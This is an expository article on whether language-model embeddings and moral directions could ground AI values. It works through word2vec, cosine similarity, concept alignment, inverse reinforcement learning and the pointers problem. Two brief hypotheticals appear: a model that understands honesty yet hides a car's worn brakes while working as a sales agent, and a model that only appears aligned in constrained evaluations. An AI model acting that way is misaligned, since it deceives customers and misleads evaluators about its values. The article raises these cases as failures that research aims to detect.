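# Semantic Embeddings and Linguistic Meaning as a Basis for Aligning the Values of Language Models

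## What would it mean to base a model's values on the meaning of words?

A semantic embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or other item, and related items have similar lists. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute embeddings for all the text they process. AI alignment is the attempt to make such programs act in accordance with human values. Some researchers have suggested using embeddings for alignment. If a model's embeddings already capture what "kind", "cruel" and "fair" mean, perhaps its values could be based on them instead of on a score that its developers supply.

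### From text to vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Because it can only calculate with numbers, it first replaces every token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* (2024) gives the length of this list for two older models as 12,288 numbers in GPT-3 and 4,096 in Llama 3. Such a list is also called a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

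Researchers once wrote such lists by hand, with a score for "furry", a score for "metallic" and so on. Today training sets the numbers, and a single number usually doesn't correspond to anything a person could name. The information is in the vectors' positions relative to one another. For example, the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair", roughly because "dog" and "cat" appear in similar sentences.

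A token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" has the same initial vector in a sentence about fishing as in one about mortgages. Each layer of the model then updates the vector at every position using the surrounding text. The vector computed at a given layer and position for a particular text is called an activation. Context matters a good deal for questions of value because right and wrong apply to whole deeds, and "kill the engine" and "kill the neighbour" use the same verb for very different deeds. Some models also return one embedding for an entire sentence.

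Developers train language models in two stages. Training to predict the next word in a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings are used to train a separate model that scores new outputs. Developers then adjust the assistant towards outputs that score well.

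### Closeness and direction

The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, points out the trouble with it, which is that long vectors get large dot products merely for being long. Dividing by the two lengths removes the bias and gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},\qquad a\cdot b=\sum_i a_i b_i,\qquad \lVert a\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

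A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two items are overall. To place an item on one particular scale, such as good to bad, researchers need a direction, a line through the space along which that attribute increases. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, find one by subtraction. They take 48 sentences about morally good acts and 48 about morally bad ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract the bad average from the good one. They do this separately at every layer. The position of any other item along the direction is its projection:

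$$d=\bar{x}_{\text{good}}-\bar{x}_{\text{bad}},\qquad p(v)=\frac{v\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Cho and colleagues use the plain inner product $v\cdot d$, which differs only in the unit of measurement.

Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, and that the good sentences average (0.5, 0.3) and the bad ones (−0.5, 0.3). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives (1, 0), a direction that runs from bad to good along the first axis. The second axis cancels because both averages have the same value on it. If "rescue" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "theft" is at (−0.6, 0.8), the projection of "rescue" onto this direction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and that of "theft" is −0.6. Because both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is (0.8)(−0.6) + (0.6)(0.8) = 0. The two words are therefore neither alike nor opposite overall, but they fall on opposite sides of the scale from bad to good.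 The second axis might record how dramatic an event is, which rescues and thefts have in common.

The subtraction only works if the two sets of sentences differ only in moral value. If the good sentences were also a little more dramatic, with an average of (0.5, 0.4) compared with (−0.5, 0.2) for the bad ones, the direction would be (1, 0.2), and every dramatic event would get a somewhat higher moral score.

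### Value-as-semantics

The plainest version of the proposal comes from a workshop poster, *Value as Semantic Embedding* (Leshinskaya and Chakroff, 2023). AI agents ordinarily represent value as a single number for how desirable a state or an action is. Leshinskaya and Chakroff suggest placing that number within a large semantic embedding (they used one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5), and they call the result "value-as-semantics". Value is still a number, like the 0.8 and the −0.6 above, but one can assign it to anything language can express.

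Basing values on the meaning of words differs from using a reward function, as in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect a high score. A reward function $R:\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\to\mathbb{R}$ maps each pair of a state and an action to one real number. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards as "a proxy for values". In one of its examples, a person walking through a city can get coffee at a bakery or at a fast-food restaurant. Suppose the reward is 10 for the bakery and 4 for the restaurant. An agent needs only those two numbers to choose between them, but the numbers contain no reason for the preference and don't extend to a tea stall that the designer left off the map. With word meanings, the phrase "a tea stall run by a neighbour" has a vector,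 and therefore a projection, as soon as someone types it.

A vector also has more than one projection. Cho and colleagues observe that people distinguish the merit of a kind act from that of a tasty dinner or a well-formed sentence, and that an agent must do the same to act well. An embedding can represent moral, culinary and grammatical merit along separate directions, whereas a single reward combines them into one number.

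The contrast is less sharp for present-day assistants. The scoring model in reinforcement learning from human feedback also takes text as its input, and is usually a language model itself, so it too can score anything that can be written down. But it learns to score from people's ratings of outputs, which may combine honesty, politeness and a nice layout. Value-as-semantics is instead an attempt to find separate kinds of good in what a model has already learned from text. It assumes that moral value can be separated from other attributes, an assumption that Leshinskaya and Chakroff set out to test in their poster.

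Sotala's earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes a similar idea. It defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, so it also places value in representations, though human ones. LaCroix (2022) takes an AI system's "values" to be its objective function and argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. One could accept that argument and still reject value-as-semantics, because a machine might need language to learn what people want and then store the answer as an ordinary reward.

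### Three things called alignment

Papers on this subject use "alignment" for at least three relations between people and machines, and an argument can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items in the same pattern of similarities. Suppose people rate the difference between a dog and a cat as 1, and the difference between either animal and a chair as 5. If a model's vectors for dog and cat are 0.2 apart, and the vector for chair is 0.9 from one and 1.0 from the other, the patterns agree well, even though the units differ and nobody has matched up the coordinates. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) illustrates a lack of alignment with an alchemist and a chemist, who represent the same world in fundamentally different ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues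 list "conceptual alignment" among the names researchers have given this relation.

Concept alignment is used below in a narrower sense, to mean agreement between a person and a model on the categories they use to describe a situation. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The classifier used the human label for a different category. People can differ in this way too. A young child who sees the same amount of juice in a tall glass and a short one will think the tall glass holds more, and may find it hard to agree with an adult on a fair share. Rane and colleagues regard a match between representations as a clue to shared concepts, but not as a guarantee that a model uses those concepts as people do.

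Value alignment means that a model acts in accordance with human values. Rane and colleagues object that even those who define the term do so imprecisely, and ask whose values a system should follow when people disagree, sometimes violently. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes alignment as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines that probably no single mechanism could handle entirely. On that view, embeddings could be only part of the basis for a model's values.

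Two systems can behave alike without representing things the same way, and they can share concepts without sharing values. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate the first case with two sorting programs, quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different steps. They conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs, though they still consider it a useful tool for achieving them. A swindler is an example of the second case, since he needs much the same concept of trust as his victims but does not share their values.

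### Five claims

If embeddings are to serve as a basis for a model's values, five things have to hold:

1. Training on text gives a model's vectors meaning.
2. That meaning matches human concepts.
3. People can read values from the vectors.
4. People can change a model's values through the vectors.
5. The model acts on the values that its vectors represent.

These claims are more independent than their order suggests. An engineer might change a model's behaviour quite reliably with vectors that, by a strict philosopher's standard, have no meaning. Evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence for the one next to it, so it helps to know beforehand what the failure of each would look like.

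Quanta Magazine likens embeddings to a map whose coordinates refer only to each other and not to any territory. If that is all they are, the 0.8 for "rescue" comes only from the words that surround it in print and has no connection with anyone being pulled from a river. The embedding would lack grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol or vector to the things in the world that it is about. A model might show no sign of this in conversation. One way to look for it is to use cases where the wording doesn't match the facts, as when a thief writes that he "freed" some paintings from a damp museum. Even then, a wrong answer could come from a shallow grasp of meaning as easily as from none.

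A model might also have definite concepts that differ from ours. For example, its concept of harm might include blows and insults but not a loan that ruins a family over ten years. It would judge most sentences as we do, but it would go wrong in cases that nobody thought to test, just as the snow classifier fails when a wolf is standing on grass.

With reading, the danger is that a direction tracks the wrong thing, such as drama, as in the tilted example above, or pleasant wording. Cho and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They project a separate set of moral scenarios that people have rated and check that the projections follow the ratings. They also project items unrelated to value, such as animals of different sizes and American states with different temperatures, for which a moral direction should give no useful information. A subtler failure is value entanglement, their term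 for confusing one kind of good with another. For example, their materials include the sentence "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" in correct English and again with several mistakes, which shouldn't affect how morally good the deed is judged to be.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes two ways to change a model. Steering alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, which are the numbers set in training. The other method is to train the model further, which does change the weights. In the toy space, adding (1, 0) to "theft" moves it to (0.4, 0.8), on the good side of the line. This shift may have no effect if the rest of the model doesn't use that direction, and the paper warns that the concepts researchers measure may have little bearing on how a model performs a task. The shift could also disturb the model's grammar or facts along with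 its values. Or it might leave the values alone and change the model's information about theft, so that the model still favours good acts but now counts theft as one of them.

A model can understand a value and still fail to act on it. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's command of a value into interpreting the abstract idea, recognising it in concrete events, and applying it to concrete decisions. A model might define honesty perfectly and pick out the dishonest character in a story, yet keep quiet about a car's worn brakes when working as a sales agent. Throughout, its activations for deceit could project far towards the bad end of a good-bad scale. Behavioural tests aren't enough on their own because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note, a model may merely appear aligned in a constrained evaluation. To find this failure, researchers have to compare the projection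 for deceiving a customer with what the model does when a customer asks about the brakes.

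## Why would a mismatch of concepts lead to a mismatch of values?

A model that learns its values from people has to work out what they care about, and Rane and colleagues argue that it can't do so reliably without considering their concepts. What a person wants, and even what she can want, depends on the concepts she uses to understand her situation. Someone who doesn't know that part of the road is a bicycle lane can't want to stay out of the lane. If she waits there to cross, an observer who assumes she knows about the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

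In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues compare an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist. Both talk about "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian is explaining the mechanics of projectiles, so they would struggle to agree even on which questions are worth studying. The paper's AI examples include a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because, according to the paper, the car had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Giving pedestrians' lives a higher value won't help if the car doesn't classify the person in front of it as a pedestrian.

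Both papers conclude that concept alignment has to come before value alignment. The 2023 paper also argues this formally for machines that learn what people want by watching them.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain her behavior. The observer can then use the inferred rewards to predict what she will do in new situations. If she never eats her spinach at home, she probably won't eat it in a restaurant either. But the observer has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, usually that people choose the best option, or nearly the best, given how the world really works.

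Suppose a person walks 4 steps to goal A. Goal B is 2 steps away through a gap that she doesn't recognise as passable, and 8 steps away otherwise. If each step costs one point, an observer who assumes that she sees the gap reasons as follows:

$$R(A)-4>R(B)-2\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(A)>R(B)+2$$

An observer who knows that she doesn't see it infers much less:

$$R(A)-4>R(B)-8\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(A)>R(B)-4$$

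Suppose A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 13. She walks to A because 10 − 4 = 6 is more than 13 − 8 = 5. The first observer is now sure that she prefers A, and would fetch her things from A even when B was just as close. The second avoids this mistake but can't tell which goal she prefers, since B could be worth almost 4 points more than A or far less.

Usually an observer doesn't know whether she recognises the gap. Rane and colleagues therefore infer a person's wants and her view of the situation together. The standard method uses Bayes' rule to weigh candidate reward functions $R$ after seeing a path $\zeta$, and theirs adds a second unknown, $\tilde{T}$:

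$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad P(R,\tilde{T}\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde{T})\,P(R,\tilde{T})$$

Here $\tilde{T}$ describes what the person thinks each action will lead to, which may be simpler than the truth, $T$. This simplified version of a task is called a construal, and the walker's construal leaves out the gap.

In a simple example, either B is worth 13 to her and A 10, or the reverse, and she either recognises the gap or doesn't. The observer gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 and assumes that she always takes the better option. She would then walk to A unless she prefers B and recognises the gap. After seeing her walk to A, the observer gives each of the remaining three combinations a probability of 1/3, so the chance that she prefers A is 2/3. An observer who took it for granted that she recognises the gap would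 put that chance at 1. If she walks to B on another day, when both goals are 4 steps away along open streets, the only combination that fits both walks is that she prefers B and doesn't recognise the gap.

Rane and colleagues also adapt a result on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\left|v^{\text{construal}}-v^{\text{reward only}}\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

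The two $v$'s are the total rewards a learner collects on the real task with and without modelling the construal, and $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last factor is the largest disagreement about where any single action leads. It reaches its maximum, 2, at the gap, where a step forward takes her through in reality but leaves her in place in her construal. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180. Total rewards on such a task lie between −10 and 10, so two learners can't differ by more than 20. The bound therefore doesn't limit the loss for a mismatch this large, nor does it show that a loss occurs.

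### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues turned their coffee example into a set of mazes to look for actual losses. Alice prefers the bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that she can only enter through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is open, she goes to the fast-food restaurant. In the mazes, blocks of dark-blue squares stand for buildings, and light-blue squares called notches let a walker through. Some simulated walkers understood notches and others didn't, and each preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one.

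The hard case is a walker who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. In one of three mazes, she can reach the pink goal without using notches, and she does. In the other two she can't, so she goes to yellow. A program that inferred only her rewards inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, because she had gone there more often. A program that also inferred how she construed the mazes got her preference right. The two programs did about equally well with walkers who understood notches.

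A hundred people then watched replays of the same walks. In the hard case, 70% recognised that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% for the other walkers. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint program and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only program, but each correlation rests on four points, one per type of walker. The 70% is better evidence, since guessing would give 50% and the reward-only program inferred the opposite preference. However, the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that people might overlook them. The study therefore shows that most people can reason about a missing concept once they've been told which one it might be. The joint program had the same help, because its designers built in the one concept in doubt. Rane and colleagues admit that real situations have countless more features and that such a simple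 model wouldn't be enough.

The joint program also doesn't share the walker's concepts. It has the correct map, including the notches, and models her as having a map without them. A doctor can similarly recognize that a patient thinks antibiotics cure colds without sharing that belief. So the mazes support a weaker requirement than concept alignment, which is that an observer must model how a person sees her situation, whether or not it shares her view. The formal model also doesn't distinguish lacking a concept from missing a fact, since $\tilde{T}$ is the same whether Alice has no notion of cutting through buildings or just hasn't tried this door.

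Earlier work on other human failings supports this. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a short-sighted walker who only sees the rewards close to her. An observer that assumes she can see further concludes that the distant reward she passed up wasn't much better than the near one. In the paper's tests, wrongly assuming near-rational behaviour damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

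### Asking as well as watching

An observer could also ask the walker why she didn't go to B. If she said "I couldn't get there," that would answer the question her walk left open. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that robust value alignment is impossible without language, both among people and between people and machines.

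He bases his main argument on the premise that value alignment is a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party (the principal, such as a homeowner) appoints another (the agent, such as a builder) to act for her. He then argues that these problems come from unequal information, not from conflicting interests as such. Finally, he argues that language is uniquely good at transferring information, because words combine into messages as specific as anyone needs.

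The argument about unequal information relies on a result from economics. If the builder had no private information, the homeowner could write a contract that made him do exactly what she wanted, however greedy he was. Problems arise when he knows something she doesn't, such as how skilled he is, or does something she can't see, such as leaving out the insulation behind a wall. They can also arise when both know the truth but no court could verify it. Even two parties with identical aims can fail for lack of information. In LaCroix's toy case, one player picks a number, the other guesses it, and both win only if the guess is right. He argues that watching behaviour isn't enough, because many different reward functions explain the same actions, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to watch for long.

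These premises don't establish that language is strictly necessary for aligning values. As LaCroix grants in a note, the perfect contract belongs to an idealised economic model. It also assumes that the homeowner can enforce what she has written, which may not hold for a powerful AI with bad aims. Better communication doesn't expose the missing insulation either. The homeowner needs an inspection, because a builder who can describe the wall accurately can also lie about it. Even if language is the best way to transfer information, a model's developers might transfer enough through demonstrations, drawings or measurements of its activations. The premises do support LaCroix's weaker fallback conclusion, that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

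Conversation can also leave it unclear which concepts a speaker is using. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does fits all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent conversation with a model isn't enough to establish shared concepts. LaCroix is less demanding, and allows that a merely functional grasp of language might resolve some kinds of misalignment.

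### How much has to match?

People with somewhat different concepts cooperate all the time. Rane and colleagues accept that the word "apple" may make one person think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and that the two can still talk about apples without trouble. Larger differences take more work. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim describes the Korean concept of jeong, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. She can explain it to a foreigner, but she would have to explain a lot of Korean culture as well to convey it fully.

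In the two-goal case, how much a difference matters depends on how much it changes the lengths of the routes. Suppose the overlooked gap shortened the way to B only from 8 steps to 7. The observer who assumes that she sees it would infer R(A) > R(B) − 3 instead of R(A) > R(B) − 4, which is only a small mistake. If the gap were on a street that neither route uses, the observer would make no mistake.

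People also seem to be selective in this way. The idea of a construal comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), which defines it as a chosen subset of the cause-and-effect relations in a task. Someone crossing a living room might consider that walking towards the couch means hitting it, but ignore that pulling the coffee table would move it. The same person uses different construals for different tasks, so there is no single set of relations for a machine to match in full.

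Probably the closest thing to a published reply to the concept-alignment argument came out a year before it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether an observer's model of a person has to be perfect. Their worst case is bleak. For any observed actions in a task with continuous choices, they can construct a person who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. That person has to deviate at exactly the actions observed, however, which is unlikely in practice. If her behaviour responds smoothly to her rewards, the error stays in proportion:

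$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the numbers $\theta$ that define her rewards. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far her actual behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the model's prediction $\tilde{\pi}$, and $c$ is larger when the smoothness condition holds more strongly. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never turns a chocolate lover towards vanilla. In simulations and with data from real people, Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

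Their result is compatible with the two-goal case, because the bound depends on errors about behaviour. Overlooking one gap is a small difference in concepts, but it sends the walker to a different goal from the one the observer predicts. Some mismatches are worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case the paper considers, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

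Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, treat the match between human and machine concepts as a matter of degree. Their agents receive human scores for some acts and predict scores for new ones based on how similar they rate the acts. Suppose people score two known acts −2 each, rate them 0.5 similar to each other, and rate a new act 0.6 similar to both. In the simplest version of the theory, the prediction for the new act should be 0.6 × (−2 − 2) / (1 + 0.5) = −1.6. An agent that rates the new act only 0.3 similar to the known ones predicts −0.8, which is half as negative as it should be. If the agent instead rates the new act correctly but makes the same 0.3 error about the two known acts, rating them 0.2 similar to each other, it predicts −2.0, which is a smaller error. It therefore matters most that the agent groups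 new cases with old ones as people do. In experiments, agents with more human-like similarity ratings learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) still argues that value alignment requires a prior alignment of how people and machines represent a situation. But it accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback works where such an alignment is tacitly in place, as it may largely be for assistants trained on human writing. This position is close to the more modest suggestion in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that aligned representations could prepare a model for more targeted methods.

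### The pointers problem

All these models assume that the person and the observer attach values to the same things. The walker may be wrong about the way to B, but B is a square on the grid for both her and the observer. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth asks what happens without that assumption. Suppose the walker wants to go to B because her grandfather's ghost lives there and she wants him to be happy. An assistant could model her beliefs perfectly and still have nothing in its own model of the world that this value applies to.

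People care about trees, cars and each other's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly; ghosts are an extreme case. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables, and Wentworth argues that human values are a function of the latent variables in a person's model of the world. But people also want others to be happy in reality, not just to appear happy. An assistant that uses a person's own model therefore inherits her errors, while one that uses a better model may lack the variables she values. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, her latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

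Asking people what they prefer may not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that has people rank possible worlds from pictures. Most of them won't notice a genocide in an obscure country unless the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. The AI also can't learn from a person's choices how much she values the happiness of strangers whom those choices don't affect.

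Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien would have reason to represent them. It is less clear whether fairness is such a pattern, but a language model may well represent it, as it may represent ghosts, because people write about both. Its developers would still have to find that representation and make the model act on it rather than on something that often accompanies fairness, such as people's approval.

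A rough match between concepts might not be enough to align values. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up essay, argues from Goodhart's law that an approximate value function is almost never good enough, because a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. The bound given by Hong and colleagues leaves the same concern open, since it applies to the inferred rewards and not to the results of acting on them, and some environments amplify small errors. Concepts may need to match only where they affect a system's decisions, but that depends on which decisions the system can make. Overlooking a gap in a side street makes no difference if an assistant only carries shopping, but could affect where people can go if it redesigns the streets.

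## How does training on text produce a geometry of meaning?

A language model learns which words appear near which others in human writing. This lets it represent trees, ghosts and fairness in one vector space without direct experience of any of them. The method relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

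In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in the words that surround them. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean the same thing and occur in almost identical surroundings. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of their surroundings, because people make appointments with both but ask only an oculist for glasses.

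The British linguist J. R. Firth is better known than Harris for this idea because of his 1957 remark that we know a word by the company it keeps. Firth thought that a word's habitual company, which he called collocation, is one part of its meaning, a weaker claim than people who repeat the remark often suppose. Part of the meaning of "dark", for example, is that it goes with "night". He distinguished collocation from the concept a word expresses, and he thought that a full account of meaning also needs the situation in which people speak, including who is present and what they are doing. Harris claimed only a rough correlation between a word's company and its meaning, and Firth only that company is one component, so neither said that a word's meaning is nothing but its company. Whether a geometry learned from text amounts to meaning is a separate question from how training produces it.

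### Predicting the neighbours

Word2vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, uses the hypothesis to turn words into vectors. Its skip-gram version pairs each word in a text with its neighbours, say the five on either side. For every real pair, it makes $k$ fake ones by replacing the neighbour with a random word. Every word has two vectors, $w$ for when it is the middle word and $c$ for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the dot product $w\cdot c$ for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones, so a higher dot product means that a pair is more likely to be real.

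Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training ends up under ideal conditions:

$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k,\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a small text yields 10,000 pairs of a middle word and a neighbour. "Honest" is the middle word in 100 pairs, "trust" is the neighbour in 200, and 20 pairs contain both. The number expected by chance is 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2. The words occur together 10 times as often as expected, so their PMI is ln 10 = 2.30. With $k$ = 5, the dot product is ln 10 − ln 5 = 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.

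Counting the pairs used in training gives the same number. The program makes 5 × 100 = 500 fake pairs for "honest". Since "trust" accounts for 2% of all neighbours, about 10 of these pair "honest" with "trust". Training also includes 20 real pairs of the two words, so 20 of the 30 pairs are real, a probability of 2/3. Word2vec turns a dot product $x$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which equals 2/3 only when $x$ = ln 2. If the words had occurred together only twice, as expected by chance, the PMI would be 0, the dot product −1.61 and the probability 2/12.

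A word can have a high dot product with a neighbour without being similar to it. "Honest" and "trust" have a dot product of 0.69 because they occur together. The vectors for "honest" and "sincere" end up close because both have high dot products with "trust" and "apology" and low ones with "gearbox". Two vectors that must have similar dot products with all the same neighbours will usually be similar themselves, even if the two words never share a sentence.

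Levy and Goldberg's equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair separately. In practice they have between 100 and 1,000 numbers each, for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so training produces an approximation that gives more weight to frequent pairs. The neural network seems to contribute rather little. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan found in 2015 that older methods, which count neighbouring words, do about as well once they use the same settings.

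Subtracting the equation for one word from the equation for another cancels $k$ and leaves

$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot c=\log\frac{P(c\mid w_1)}{P(c\mid w_2)}$$

The difference between two word vectors reflects which words appear more often near one than near the other. "Brother" and "sister" differ in much the same neighbours ("he", "her", "husband") as "man" and "woman" do. This is presumably why, when Mikolov and colleagues computed "brother" − "man" + "woman", the result was closest to the vector for "sister".

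### Why "good" is close to "bad"

A film, a knee or a harvest can be good or bad, so "good" and "bad" have similar dot products with most of the words that appear near them, and their vectors end up close together. This closeness measures how easily one word can replace another in a sentence, and the easiest replacement is often the word's opposite.

Suppose "good" is at (1, 3), "bad" at (−1, 3) and "honest" at (3, 1). The vertical axis might record how widely people use an adjective. The cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, while that of "good" and "honest" is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, so an agent that looked for whatever is most similar to "good" would choose "bad" over "honest".

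The direction from "bad" to "good" runs along the horizontal axis and orders the words correctly, with projections of 3 for "honest", 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Basing values on embeddings therefore requires directions, because overall similarity can rank an act's opposite above its nearest moral equivalent.

A direction taken from a single pair of words is still a crude measure of merit. If "award" is four times as likely near "good" as near "bad", the difference vector has a dot product of ln 4 = 1.39 with the vector for "award", which seems right. But "morning" is also more likely near "good", only because "good morning" is a greeting. Averaging over many sentences, as Cho and colleagues do, should dilute such idioms. People also call both actions and meals good, so the word's neighbours reflect several kinds of merit.

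### Directions in a transformer

Word2vec gives each word one vector for every context, so it can only represent "not good" by combining "not" with "good". Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, adjust their vectors to the context in two steps per layer. A step called attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a step called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the result. Both steps add their output to a running total, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this total, $h$, with an output vector $u_y$ for each possible next token $y$:

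$$P(y\mid\text{text})=\frac{e^{h\cdot u_y}}{\sum_z e^{h\cdot u_z}},\qquad \log\frac{P(y_1\mid\text{text})}{P(y_2\mid\text{text})}=h\cdot(u_{y_1}-u_{y_2})$$

The form is close to word2vec's, except that $h$ stands for the whole preceding text instead of one word. Differences between vectors again correspond to ratios of probabilities.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts such as gender, tense or language as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes this precise using pairs of words that differ in one concept. If gender has a direction, then $u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}$ and $u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}}$ should point the same way, and researchers can use that direction to read gender from an activation $h$. Adding a suitable vector to $h$ should also make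 "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "king" relative to the French "roi". Park and colleagues found such directions in Llama 2 for a range of concepts.

Training doesn't determine the angles between output vectors. A language model makes its predictions from the dot products of a hidden vector $h$ with each word's output vector. Suppose two words have output vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), so their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If we divide the first entry of every output vector by 3 and multiply the first entry of every $h$ by 3, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the two output vectors are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two words may therefore reflect an arbitrary scaling that training happened to produce.

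Park and colleagues' remedy is a different dot product, which they call the causal inner product:

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, which measures how widely they spread along each axis and how the axes vary together. Using this product is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions, which statisticians call whitening. In the tiny vocabulary, the spread is 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so whitening divides the first entry of each vector by 3 and gives a similarity of 0 whichever version of the model we start from.

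Whitening is meant to put concepts at right angles when they can vary independently, as gender and language can. It works if those concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This is plausible for gender and language but less so for moral and pleasant, since most words for good deeds are also pleasant. Whitening might then remove an association that people also make, and so reduce agreement with human ratings somewhat.

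Some concepts don't fit on a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which matches the way the week repeats. A scale from bad to good has two ends, as a line does, but a virtue such as courage, with cowardice on one side and recklessness on the other, may not fit on a single line either.

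### Who harmed whom

The word vectors for "the guard harmed the prisoner" add up to the same total as those for "the prisoner harmed the guard", because addition ignores order. The two sentences therefore get the same score along every direction. A representation with one vector per word must also record the words' roles to distinguish the culprit from the victim.

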